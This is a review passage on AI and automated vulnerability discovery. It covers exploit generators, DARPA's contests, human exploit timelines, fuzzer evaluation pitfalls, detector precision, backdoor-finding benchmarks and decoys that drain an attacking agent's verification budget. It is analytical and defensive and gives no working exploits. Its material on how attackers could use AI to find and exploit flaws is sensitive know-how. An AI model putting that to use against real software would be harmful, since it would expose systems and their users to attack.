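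The next system from Heelan, Melham and Kroening, *Gollum* (2019), built complete exploits from inputs that triggered an overflow. To avoid wasted searches, it first ran the program with a special memory manager that provides any layout on request, and learned which layouts would lead to an exploit. It then looked for a way to produce one of those layouts under the real memory manager. Gollum built exploits for ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters, five of which had no public exploit.

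Gollum still relied on considerable assumptions. The user had to supply a way around address randomisation. The target could not have control-flow integrity, a mitigation that restricts where a program may jump. The heap had to behave predictably from a known starting state, and the attacker had to be able to run scripts in the interpreter already. Heelan and colleagues said their work was "several steps" from automatic exploitation of a target such as Chrome on Windows 10.

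### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whole systems instead of single techniques. In the August 2016 final, seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own without human help. They had to find flaws in unfamiliar binaries, prove the flaws were real, and repair their own copies.

The organisers made this feasible by simplifying the setting. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system written for the contest with only seven system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system), while Linux has hundreds. A machine could prove a flaw either by controlling both the next instruction the program ran and one other value in the processor, or by reading four bytes of secret memory. Both are primitives, so a machine could score without running its own code.

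ForAllSecure, a company that members of the Carnegie Mellon group had founded, won with a developed version of Mayhem. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers how Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, another of the winning systems, used fuzzing and symbolic execution. Heap flaws remained a weak point even in this simplified setting. Heelan and colleagues note that the machines exploited only one heap flaw in the final, and suspect that this success was accidental.

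Mayhem then played against human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, which used the same simplified system that year, and finished last of 15. Its bug finding seems to have carried over better to ordinary software. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports new bugs in OpenSSL and in a small web server, though a vendor has an incentive to pick flattering examples.

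### How long human specialists took

Since the tools could not handle hardened software, the realistic baseline for exploitation is a skilled person. The best public data on such people come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study based on records of 207 zero-days that a private group gathered between 2002 and 2016, most of them with exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the group's members were active in the grey and white markets, where governments and software makers buy information about flaws.

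The median time to develop an exploit was 22 days. Ablon (2017) showed in a conference talk on the data that more than 70% took 31 days or less. The slowest took about two and a half years, according to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*. These times describe experienced specialists working on flaws they thought worth the effort, and exclude flaws that never became exploits. A typical attacker would have needed longer, and many would have failed.

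N-days should be quicker to exploit, because the patch points to the flaw. Yet *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The most likely explanation is that the two sources timed different things. RAND's data come from specialists who had chosen to work on a flaw, while the gap between a patch and the first attack can include weeks when nobody was trying. Xiao and colleagues also mention the WannaCry worm, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but the exploit it used already existed when the patch came out, so the delay is weak evidence of development time.

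A zero-day in the RAND collection stayed unknown to the public, and therefore useful, for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became known within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the collection's zero-days in a typical year, 0.87% in 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon suggests that searchers may rarely find the same flaw either because flaws are so plentiful or because they are hard to find.

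She also cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. The study compared one private collection with public information, so if a rival group secretly held the same flaw, the data would not show it. Others therefore probably found these flaws at a higher rate than the study measured. Public bug records also give higher figures. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) puts rediscovery at 10.1% overall, ranging from 2.4% to 21.9% by product.

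### Where AI had the most room to help

Bug finding was automated on a large scale long before exploitation was. By the end of 2016, OSS-Fuzz was continuously testing open-source projects. The published exploit generators, by contrast, had together produced a few dozen exploits, nearly all for simple flaws and without the main mitigations in place. Writing a harder exploit took a specialist several weeks.

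A specialist who spends 22 days on each exploit finishes about 16 a year. Having 500 promising crashes instead of 50 might let the specialist choose easier ones, but it would not otherwise increase that total. Cutting the time per exploit to 11 days would double it. AI could therefore help more by turning known flaws into exploits than by finding more flaws, especially for attackers who could not hire a specialist. Xiao and colleagues similarly judge that scarce expertise had held back exploit development more than any other stage of an N-day attack.

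Logic flaws are an important exception. Someone who discovers that the photo viewer accepts an empty password can open the private album without arranging memory or defeating any mitigation. Mayhem found a flaw in a media program that let an attacker insert commands, and according to the Carnegie Mellon overview, neither address randomisation nor non-executable memory would have stopped the attack. Logic flaws were not rare, and Ablon counts 67 in the RAND collection. An AI system that reliably found the logic flaws that fuzzers miss would give an attacker working exploits with little further work.

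## What have fuzzing researchers learned about testing a bug finder?

Fuzzer developers have published hundreds of papers, often claiming that a new tool outperforms an old one. Since 2018, several groups have checked how well the experiments support such claims and found serious problems. The same problems can distort tests of AI agents, because an agent's results also depend on chance, its starting point and how long it runs.

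### One run proves little

A fuzzer changes its inputs at random, so two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can give very different results. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found problems with every evaluation. Seventeen, including the papers on Mayhem and Driller, didn't report how many times each fuzzer was run, which Klees and colleagues took to mean once. The Mayhem paper also named no baseline, though this matters less for a tool whose main achievement was producing exploits at all.

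Klees and colleagues then spent more than 50,000 CPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on experiments of their own. They compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version whose designers had reported better results. Their crash counts for nm, a small utility that lists the names in a compiled file, show how easily the winner can change:

| Test on nm | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each | just over 1,200 | about 800 |
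| Median of 30 runs from an empty file, after 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| Median from one valid file, after 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Median from three sample files, after 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Median from three sample files, after 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

Starting files could matter more than the choice of fuzzer. On the video program FFmpeg, AFL with its coverage feedback turned off found no crashes when it started from an empty file. When it started from one valid video, it found a median of 5,000 crashes, while ordinary AFL found 102.

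Klees and colleagues recommended many runs (they used 30) of at least 24 hours each, and a statistical test of the difference between fuzzers. Few researchers followed this advice. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the studies it listed had used 30 runs. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63% contained no statistical test. Another 15% used the Mann–Whitney U test with five runs or fewer.

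With three runs per fuzzer, that test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. It uses only the order of the results, and six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. In two of the 20, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so two equally good fuzzers would produce even this most extreme result 10% of the time.

### How 57,142 crashes shrank to nine bugs

Any caption longer than 64 characters can trigger the photo viewer's overflow, so a fuzzer could produce thousands of crashing images from one missing check. Researchers need to remove the duplicates. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if the run made a jump that no earlier crash had made, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had made. AFL can count the same flaw many times, because the program can reach it by many routes.

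Klees and colleagues measured the exaggeration on cxxfilt, a utility that decodes names generated by compilers. They built 812 successive versions and ran every crashing input on each one. If an input stopped causing a crash after a repair, they attributed that input to the bug the repair had fixed. Nine repairs accounted for nearly all of the 57,142 "unique" crashes. AFLFast had found significantly more of these crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs could have been due to chance (p = 0.066).

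Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program had called. This produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, much closer but still far too many. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could have missed a bug the fuzzer had found.

Counting official vulnerability records is not a reliable way to test a bug finder. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that 35 fuzzing papers had claimed as discoveries. Maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and 26% were still not public, so the valid share may be higher than 43%. One paper claimed seven vulnerabilities in current browser engines, but the browsers' developers had rejected all seven as invalid.

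### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

About a fifth of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed left at least one relevant leading fuzzer out of their comparisons, and four papers did not compare the new tool with the one it was built on. Only eight papers gave one fuzzer more resources than another, but another 15% didn't give enough detail for a reader to tell whether resources were equal. In one of the eight, the new fuzzer had twice as many processor cores, and in four it had extra time to analyse the program before the timed test began.

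Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. They chose papers that had already caught their attention, so the failures don't give a rate for the whole field. The individual cases are still instructive:

- FuzzJIT's designers reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code than the rival Fuzzilli on three JavaScript engines. In the repeat it covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.
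- MemLock produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs but found three bugs to AFL's four. On another program, it found the crashes its designers had claimed only when the testers artificially reduced the memory available for the stack, as the original team had done without saying so in the paper.
- DARWIN, whose paper won an award, uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which changes to make to an input. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm with random choices and found no significant difference in coverage.

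The DARWIN experiment is an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. DARWIN did slightly better than AFL overall, so someone comparing only the two complete tools would have credited the evolutionary algorithm with a gain it may not have caused.

### Planted flaws, real flaws and coverage

Counting bugs is easiest when the tester knows where they are. LAVA, a system from 2016, automatically inserts flaws into existing programs. Its benchmark, LAVA-M, prints a distinctive message when an input triggers a flaw, so duplicates are easy to recognise. Klees and colleagues recommended LAVA over crash counts, but researchers have since largely turned against it. Schloegel and colleagues explain that the planted flaws are easy for a fuzzer to find and don't resemble real bugs, so a high score may not carry over to ordinary software.

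Magma uses real flaws instead. Its designers took bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into recent versions of the same programs. The latest release has 138 bugs in nine programs. Hazimeh and Herrera (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, stress that the benchmark separates reaching a bug (running the faulty code) from triggering it (meeting the conditions under which it does harm). *Magma* (2020) reports that, for one bug, all seven fuzzers reached the faulty code within 15 seconds, but six of them did not trigger the bug in a week.

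Coverage is a popular substitute for counting bugs because every run produces plenty of it, even on a program with no known bugs. FuzzBench, Google's free service for comparing fuzzers, relies mainly on coverage. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested whether coverage is a reliable substitute by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software reduced these to 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers cut those to 235 by hand.

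Fuzzers that covered more code did find more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. Yet the fuzzer with the best coverage was often not the one that found the most bugs. Böhme and colleagues compared the two rankings with a standard measure of agreement:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of fuzzers. An agreement of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose coverage ranks four fuzzers 1, 2, 3, 4 and bugs rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each fuzzer's two ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the agreement is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. For the real fuzzers, the agreement was only 0.49 after 23 hours.

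*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) found that bug counts themselves may be unreliable, so their disagreement with coverage doesn't necessarily make coverage a poor guide to bug finding. The team split the benchmark programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and repeated this for many different splits. Coverage gave similar rankings on both halves, but on FuzzBench the rankings by bug count agreed only weakly with each other. Coverage on one half even predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, which was designed for counting bugs, the two were about equally good predictors.

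Counting bugs is the most direct test of a bug finder, but bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can reorder a ranking. Small differences in bug counts are meaningful only after many runs on many programs. This problem is probably worse for benchmarks that count working exploits, since exploitable flaws are even rarer.

### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

A tester with more computers can find the same flaws sooner, but finding additional flaws is much harder. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran fuzzers on almost 300 programs for a total of more than four CPU-years. They estimated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But finding each further flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines again.

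The reason is that some flaws are much harder to hit than others. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is the chance that at least one of the n inputs triggers that flaw. Suppose the photo viewer has three flaws, triggered by one input in a million, one in ten million and one in 100 million. A million inputs would find about 0.7 flaws on average, ten million about 1.7, and 100 million about 2.6. Each tenfold increase in inputs finds roughly one more flaw.

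Böhme and Falk apply this to a hypothetical case in which Google no longer finds bugs by fuzzing on 25,000 machines. Google then fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. Under this law, an attacker who merely copies the defender's method would find few new bugs in software the defender has already fuzzed heavily.

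Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by rescaling the timings of single runs, assuming that the machines could share their discoveries instantly. This favours larger fleets, so in practice fuzzing would need more machines than the law predicts. The law also assumes a fuzzer that doesn't learn from its results, although AFL and libFuzzer, which do, mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was LibXML2, where coverage suddenly began to rise faster during a long run.

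More importantly for AI, the law describes running more of the same tool, and a different tool has different probabilities of finding each flaw. A flaw behind an exact check may be almost impossible to reach with random changes to the input but easy for an agent that reads the check. A new method can therefore quickly find many flaws in software that fuzzers have tested for years. Its early success may not last, because it will also run out of easy discoveries.

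A simple statistic shows how close a search is to that point. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next input will show something new:

chance of something new ≈ (events seen exactly once) ÷ (inputs run)

To see why it works, suppose each input triggers one event, such as taking a particular path through the program. If an event has been seen exactly once, the input that triggered it did something none of the other inputs did. The fraction of such inputs therefore estimates how often a new input will trigger an event not seen before.

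If a fuzzer has run ten million inputs and seen 20 paths exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path is 20 ÷ 10,000,000, or two in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the expected wait for a new path is about eight minutes. If only five paths have been seen exactly once after a billion inputs, the estimate falls to five in a billion, and the expected wait is more than two days. The same arithmetic works for an agent. If 50 runs each report one verified flaw, and four of the flaws appear only once, the next run has about an 8% chance of finding a new one.

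The estimate assumes the search method stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its starting files as it goes, so the result is only approximate. A new path also isn't necessarily a flaw, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing remains.

### Five rules for evaluating AI

The fuzzing studies support five rules for anyone testing whether an AI system is good at finding flaws.

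1. Compare it with a strong non-AI baseline. This means a current fuzzer that a competent person has set up for the target. To show that the language model deserves the credit, the tester also needs to run the same system without the model.
2. Give both sides equal budgets. A fuzzer uses processor time, while an agent also uses a model that charges by the amount of text. Money is therefore the most practical common unit, and it should include any preparation.
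3. Repeat the trials and report the spread. An attacker who can afford ten attempts may care most about the best one, but has to pay for all ten.
4. Count distinct, verified flaws. Crashes exaggerate the total, and an agent can also report flaws that don't exist.
5. Use unseen targets. Developers can tune a fuzzer to familiar programs, and a language model may have read the bug report or the patch during training.

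The last rule conflicts with using realistic bugs. Documented real bugs may be in a model's training data, while newly planted ones may be as unrepresentative as LAVA's. Previously unknown bugs avoid both problems, but nobody can say how many of them the system missed.

### How much credit AI deserves in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) was a successor to its Cyber Grand Challenge, and most of the competing systems combined fuzzers with language models. In the final in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in C and Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems scored points for inputs that made a program fail and for repairs, but not for taking control of a program, so the contest is evidence about finding flaws rather than exploiting them.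 It is only indirect evidence about binaries, because the systems had the source code.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) supplied the baseline that the competition lacked. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without a language model, and found 34 of the 63 flaws the organisers had prepared. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

The baseline also had advantages. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that they knew led to a flaw, combined the results of three attempts and avoided the problems of managing dozens of projects at once. Those problems mattered in the final, which Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the fact that Team Atlanta's system kept running while others broke down. They estimate that a system that reliably applied plain fuzzing and a basic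 repair agent would have finished in the top three.

Six of the competing systems nevertheless each found between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzing baseline missed, and together they found 22 of the 29. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that pointed to a recent change in the code, which narrowed the search considerably. Others required an input in a complicated format, or one that would survive a transformation such as decompression. A language model can work out such requirements by reading the code.

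It is harder to say which component found these flaws, because Zhang and colleagues did no ablation. Moving seven large systems onto one platform and rerunning them would have cost too much. Their evidence for crediting language models is largely indirect. Three teams added language models to mostly basic fuzzing and still found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. One of these teams, described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025), finished fourth with 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days. Two other teams used an older, non-AI technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but found no unique flaws with it in the tasks about recent code changes.

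This makes it likely that language models contributed substantially, but it doesn't measure how much. Some teams had collected better starting files in advance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs or a different fuzzer might have found more. Many of the paper's authors also belonged to Team Atlanta, whose fuzzing component was the baseline, although the contest results came from the organisers' database.

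The final also produced both overcounts and undercounts of flaws. One system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Several systems treated five separate overflows in one function as duplicates because they differed only by line number. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that models could not have seen them in training, but some were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag".

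The budgets were also unequal. The baseline used 8,906 CPU-hours over its three attempts, which would cost about $450 at an illustrative five cents per CPU-hour. Each team had up to $135,000, though none spent it all. That money also paid for repairs and for searching code that contained no planted flaw. A fuzzer with a larger budget would probably have found a few more flaws, but Böhme and Falk's law suggests that the gain would have been modest. The AI results are also dated, since Zhang and colleagues report that models' security skills jumped in early 2026.

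A fuzzer needs no separate step to establish that a crash is real, but an agent has to verify the flaws it suspects, and a matched-cost comparison would have to include that work. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 300 runs in which an agent searched OSS-Fuzz projects for flaws. Verifying a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as forming the suspicion, and used 73.8% of the agent's time. The agent abandoned 63% of the checks it started.

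## What is a detector's accuracy worth to an attacker?

A person or program has to check every alarm a detector raises. Most code is sound, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real flaws. An attacker's gain from a better detector therefore depends on how many false alarms it raises and how much work each check takes.

### Twenty flaws among 10,000 functions

Recall is the share of real flaws that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of functions that contain a flaw:

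precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, and a detector has a recall of 90%. It flags 18 of the flawed functions. The number of false alarms depends on how it treats the other 9,980:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Checks per true flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
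| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | about 29 |
| 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% | about 6.5 |

Raising recall to 100% would help much less. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would then find all 20 flaws, but the attacker would still need about 26 checks per flaw.

If each check takes a specialist half a day, the lower false-positive rate cuts the work per true flaw from about 14 days to just over three, but it doesn't make any flaw easier to exploit. An attacker may also care less about recall than a defender, who wants to repair all 20 flaws. The attacker may need only one and can accept a detector that misses most of them if its alarms are usually right.

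Two common scores hide these differences. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so a detector that called every function sound would be 99.8% accurate and find nothing. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detectors in the table have F1 scores of about 0.07 and 0.26. F1 reflects low precision when flaws are rare, but many benchmarks contain far more flaws than real programs do, so precision looks better on them than it would be in practice.

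### How learned detectors lost their high scores

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers trained neural networks on functions labelled vulnerable or sound, usually in source code. Some networks learned shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) re-examined the data behind one detector, VulDeePecker, and found that certain buffer sizes appeared in only one of the two classes. A simple linear classifier using short sequences of code did better than VulDeePecker on the same data.

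Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six leading detectors. Such detectors had reached up to 70% accuracy on standard benchmarks. Scores fell when the code was changed in ways that didn't affect its behaviour, such as renaming variables. Training on altered code helped only when the test code had been altered in the same way. Detectors trained on the usual data did worse than guessing, on average, when tested on a mix of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions.

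The data also had more basic faults. Many datasets labeled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although a fix often changes surrounding code too. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites a manual check in which only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a popular dataset, were correct. In another dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data.

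Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 non-vulnerable ones. They removed duplicates and tested detectors only on code newer than their training examples. StarCoder2, a language model they had trained on BigVul, scored an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was still 97%, because nearly all the test functions were non-vulnerable. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 on PrimeVul to only 18.05%.

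Ding and colleagues also measured how many flaws a detector misses when its false-positive rate is capped at 0.5%. The five open models they trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92%. In the invented program, the best of them would find about two of the 20 flaws and raise 50 false alarms. An attacker would have to check roughly 23 alarms per true flaw, hardly better than with the detector that has a 5% false-positive rate.

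Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, questioned whether it makes sense to judge a function vulnerable without seeing the rest of the program. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, and found that between 39% and 65% of each dataset's labels were correct. For all 151 functions that really were vulnerable, a reader needed to see other code to know it. In the photo viewer, for example, the function that copies a caption is harmless if all its callers check the length first. Yet a classifier that saw only word counts scored about as well as the leading detectors. The old high scores are therefore weak evidence that detectors can find flaws, and some of the low scores on cleaner data may come from questions that nobody could answer from a single function.

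### Newer models and repaired functions

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated the paired test with more recent models. A model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. On six sets of pairs, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right.

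Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% right, but these models were not guessing. A detector that flags any function with probability p, whatever the code, gets this share of pairs right:

p × (1 − p)

It also gets the same share exactly backwards. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the part of the score that comes from luck. The results for four models on 1,000 pairs show how much this matters:

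| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 1.9% | 15.8 points | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 3.7% | 21.7 points | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 9.5 points | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 mainly because it flagged almost every function. Flagging all of them would score 0.67 on this balanced set. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also got far more backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on these pairs, and the corrected score was indistinguishable from zero for 37 of them, including many small open models.

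These models saw one function at a time and had no tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about a current agent that can read the calling code and run the program. Nobody measured how well human experts would do on the same pairs. The results do show that a bare verdict of "vulnerable" is worth little until someone checks it.

### Backdoors hidden in stripped binaries

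Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested agents on compiled programs. They built their benchmark, BinaryAudit, by adding backdoors, which are hidden ways in for anyone who knows the trigger, to open-source network software. The agents received stripped binaries and free reverse-engineering tools, and in most tasks they had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor.

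Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. On clean binaries, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. The rate varied by program. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*, which uses a clean copy of the load balancer Sozu, the models answered correctly in 97% of runs.

Suppose one in 1,000 binaries that a company installs contains a backdoor. At the best model's detection rate and the overall false-alarm rate, the company would investigate about 570 alarms for each backdoor it found. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical tool would need a false-positive rate below 0.001%.

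Someone writes a backdoor to do something forbidden, so it often leaves a conspicuous trace that an accidental flaw, such as a missing length check, does not. Within five minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server's library after noticing that the library could run system commands. The library also still contained the function's descriptive name, which a fully stripped program would not. But a backdoor can also resemble a legitimate feature. In another server, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed this was normal and never traced the commands to the network.

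BinaryAudit therefore shows that early-2026 agents could operate the tools and sometimes understand code without names. The agents did not have to trigger anything, and the benchmark cannot show how often they would find a memory error. Having agents search whole binaries for accidental flaws is a better test of that. The benchmark also shows little about exploitation, since a backdoor usually gives its finder access without having to defeat mitigations.

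### How a cheap oracle changes the cost of a false alarm

False alarms matter less when a program can check them. If an agent suspects the photo viewer's caption code, it can build an image with a long caption and open it with a sanitizer running. A memory error confirms the flaw. If nothing happens, the agent can move on, having wasted some computing time but none of a specialist's. The cost of a confirmed flaw is then

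(cost of the scan + alarms × cost per check) ÷ confirmed flaws

Suppose scanning the 10,000 functions costs $100 and automatically checking each flagged function costs $2. Finding each of the 18 flaws then costs about $63 with the 5% false-positive rate and about $19 with the 1% rate. The attacker can afford either. If a specialist must do the checks at $400 each, the costs per flaw rise to about $11,500 and $2,600. A cheap automatic check can therefore be worth more to an attacker than a more accurate detector.

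However, the oracle can only check an input that the agent has already built. If the agent builds one for only nine of the 18 flaws, recall falls to 45% and the cost of each confirmed flaw doubles.

Logic flaws have no general oracle because the rules they break differ between programs. A false alarm about a logic flaw therefore often stays on the list until someone who understands the program rejects it.

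### Decoys that use up an agent's budget

Agents spend most of their time on verification, so a defender can try to waste that time. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang and colleagues tested this with RedHerring, which adds decoys to a program's source code. Each decoy imitates a real vulnerability but sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy, so attackers can't exploit it.

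The condition has to be easy for the defender to verify and hard for anyone else. In one version, the program squares a number taken from the input, divides by a published number N, and runs the dangerous-looking code only if the remainder is A. Suppose N is 21 and A is 5. A number with remainder 5 when divided by 21 has remainder 2 when divided by 3, but a square divided by 3 can only have remainder 0 or 1. Anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can therefore easily see that the condition is impossible. RedHerring uses an N of 2,048 bits and keeps its two prime factors secret. There is no known practical way to tell whether a solution exists without those factors.

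Zhang and colleagues ran agents on 70 instances (particular versions of programs, each set up for testing) from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects, with and without five decoys. Each run lasted at most three hours or 300 rounds. With decoys present, agents confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities, depending on which of five models they used. They devoted 30.6% to 51.5% of the text they generated to the decoys, and the models that devoted the most to decoys had the largest drops in confirmed vulnerabilities.

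Warning the agent helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues told one model that the code might contain decoys, it still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also reduced the number it found in the unaltered programs, presumably because the model dismissed some real flaws. Harmless extra code had the smallest effect because it gave the agent nothing to verify, although the agent generated more text in response to it than to some simpler decoys.

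This is good evidence that the agents' budget for checking limited what they found. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once and counted distinct crash signatures, which can overstate the number of flaws. They used only open-weight models, since Claude and GPT models refused the task. The agents also had the source code, so the study doesn't show how well decoys would survive compilation or how a binary analyst would handle them. Decoys would probably hinder a plain fuzzer very little, because its inputs would fail the impossible condition and it would continue without analysing the failure.

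Decoys made the source code 13.8% larger, which gives the defender more code to maintain. They also protect only against discovery, so an attacker who already knows of a flaw can exploit it as before.

### Did small models match Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Within days, Stanislav Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the discovery work did not need such a model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws.

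Fort gave eight small, cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system, along with some background on where its data came from. The function contained a 17-year-old overflow that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding, and all eight models flagged it. Only one of eight models fully recovered the reasoning behind a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models had been told where to look and given hints about what to look for.

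A reader then pointed out that one of the models also flagged the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* compared the test to telling a needle from one piece of straw, when the hard part is searching the haystack. If two-thirds of sound functions were flagged, the invented program would produce more than 6,600 false alarms for its 20 flaws. The rate across all sound functions is probably much lower, because a freshly repaired function is unusually easy to mistake for a vulnerable one, but Fort's test did not measure it.

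Finding the vulnerable function is most of the work in a search for zero-days. With an N-day, an attacker can identify both the function and the flaw from the patch, so a model that only recognises the flaw adds little.

AISLE answered the objection with a larger test. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, then has the model review its own findings several times. He ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error still under investigation. All of AISLE's experiments together cost less than $100 in model fees.

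This shows that cheap models can help find new flaws without anyone pointing them to the function. But Fort doesn't report how many of the examined findings were false, so nobody can calculate the precision. His repeat test of the Mythos flaw was also narrower than the kernel scan, because he ran it only on the file that contained the flaw. In that test, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version.

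clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the same scanner on about 50 files around the flaw. With the model Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the automatic review, of which one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw that Mythos had found. That is a precision of 3.3%, almost the same as in the invented example. With a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner noticed the Mythos flaw but discarded it when its repeated reviews disagreed.

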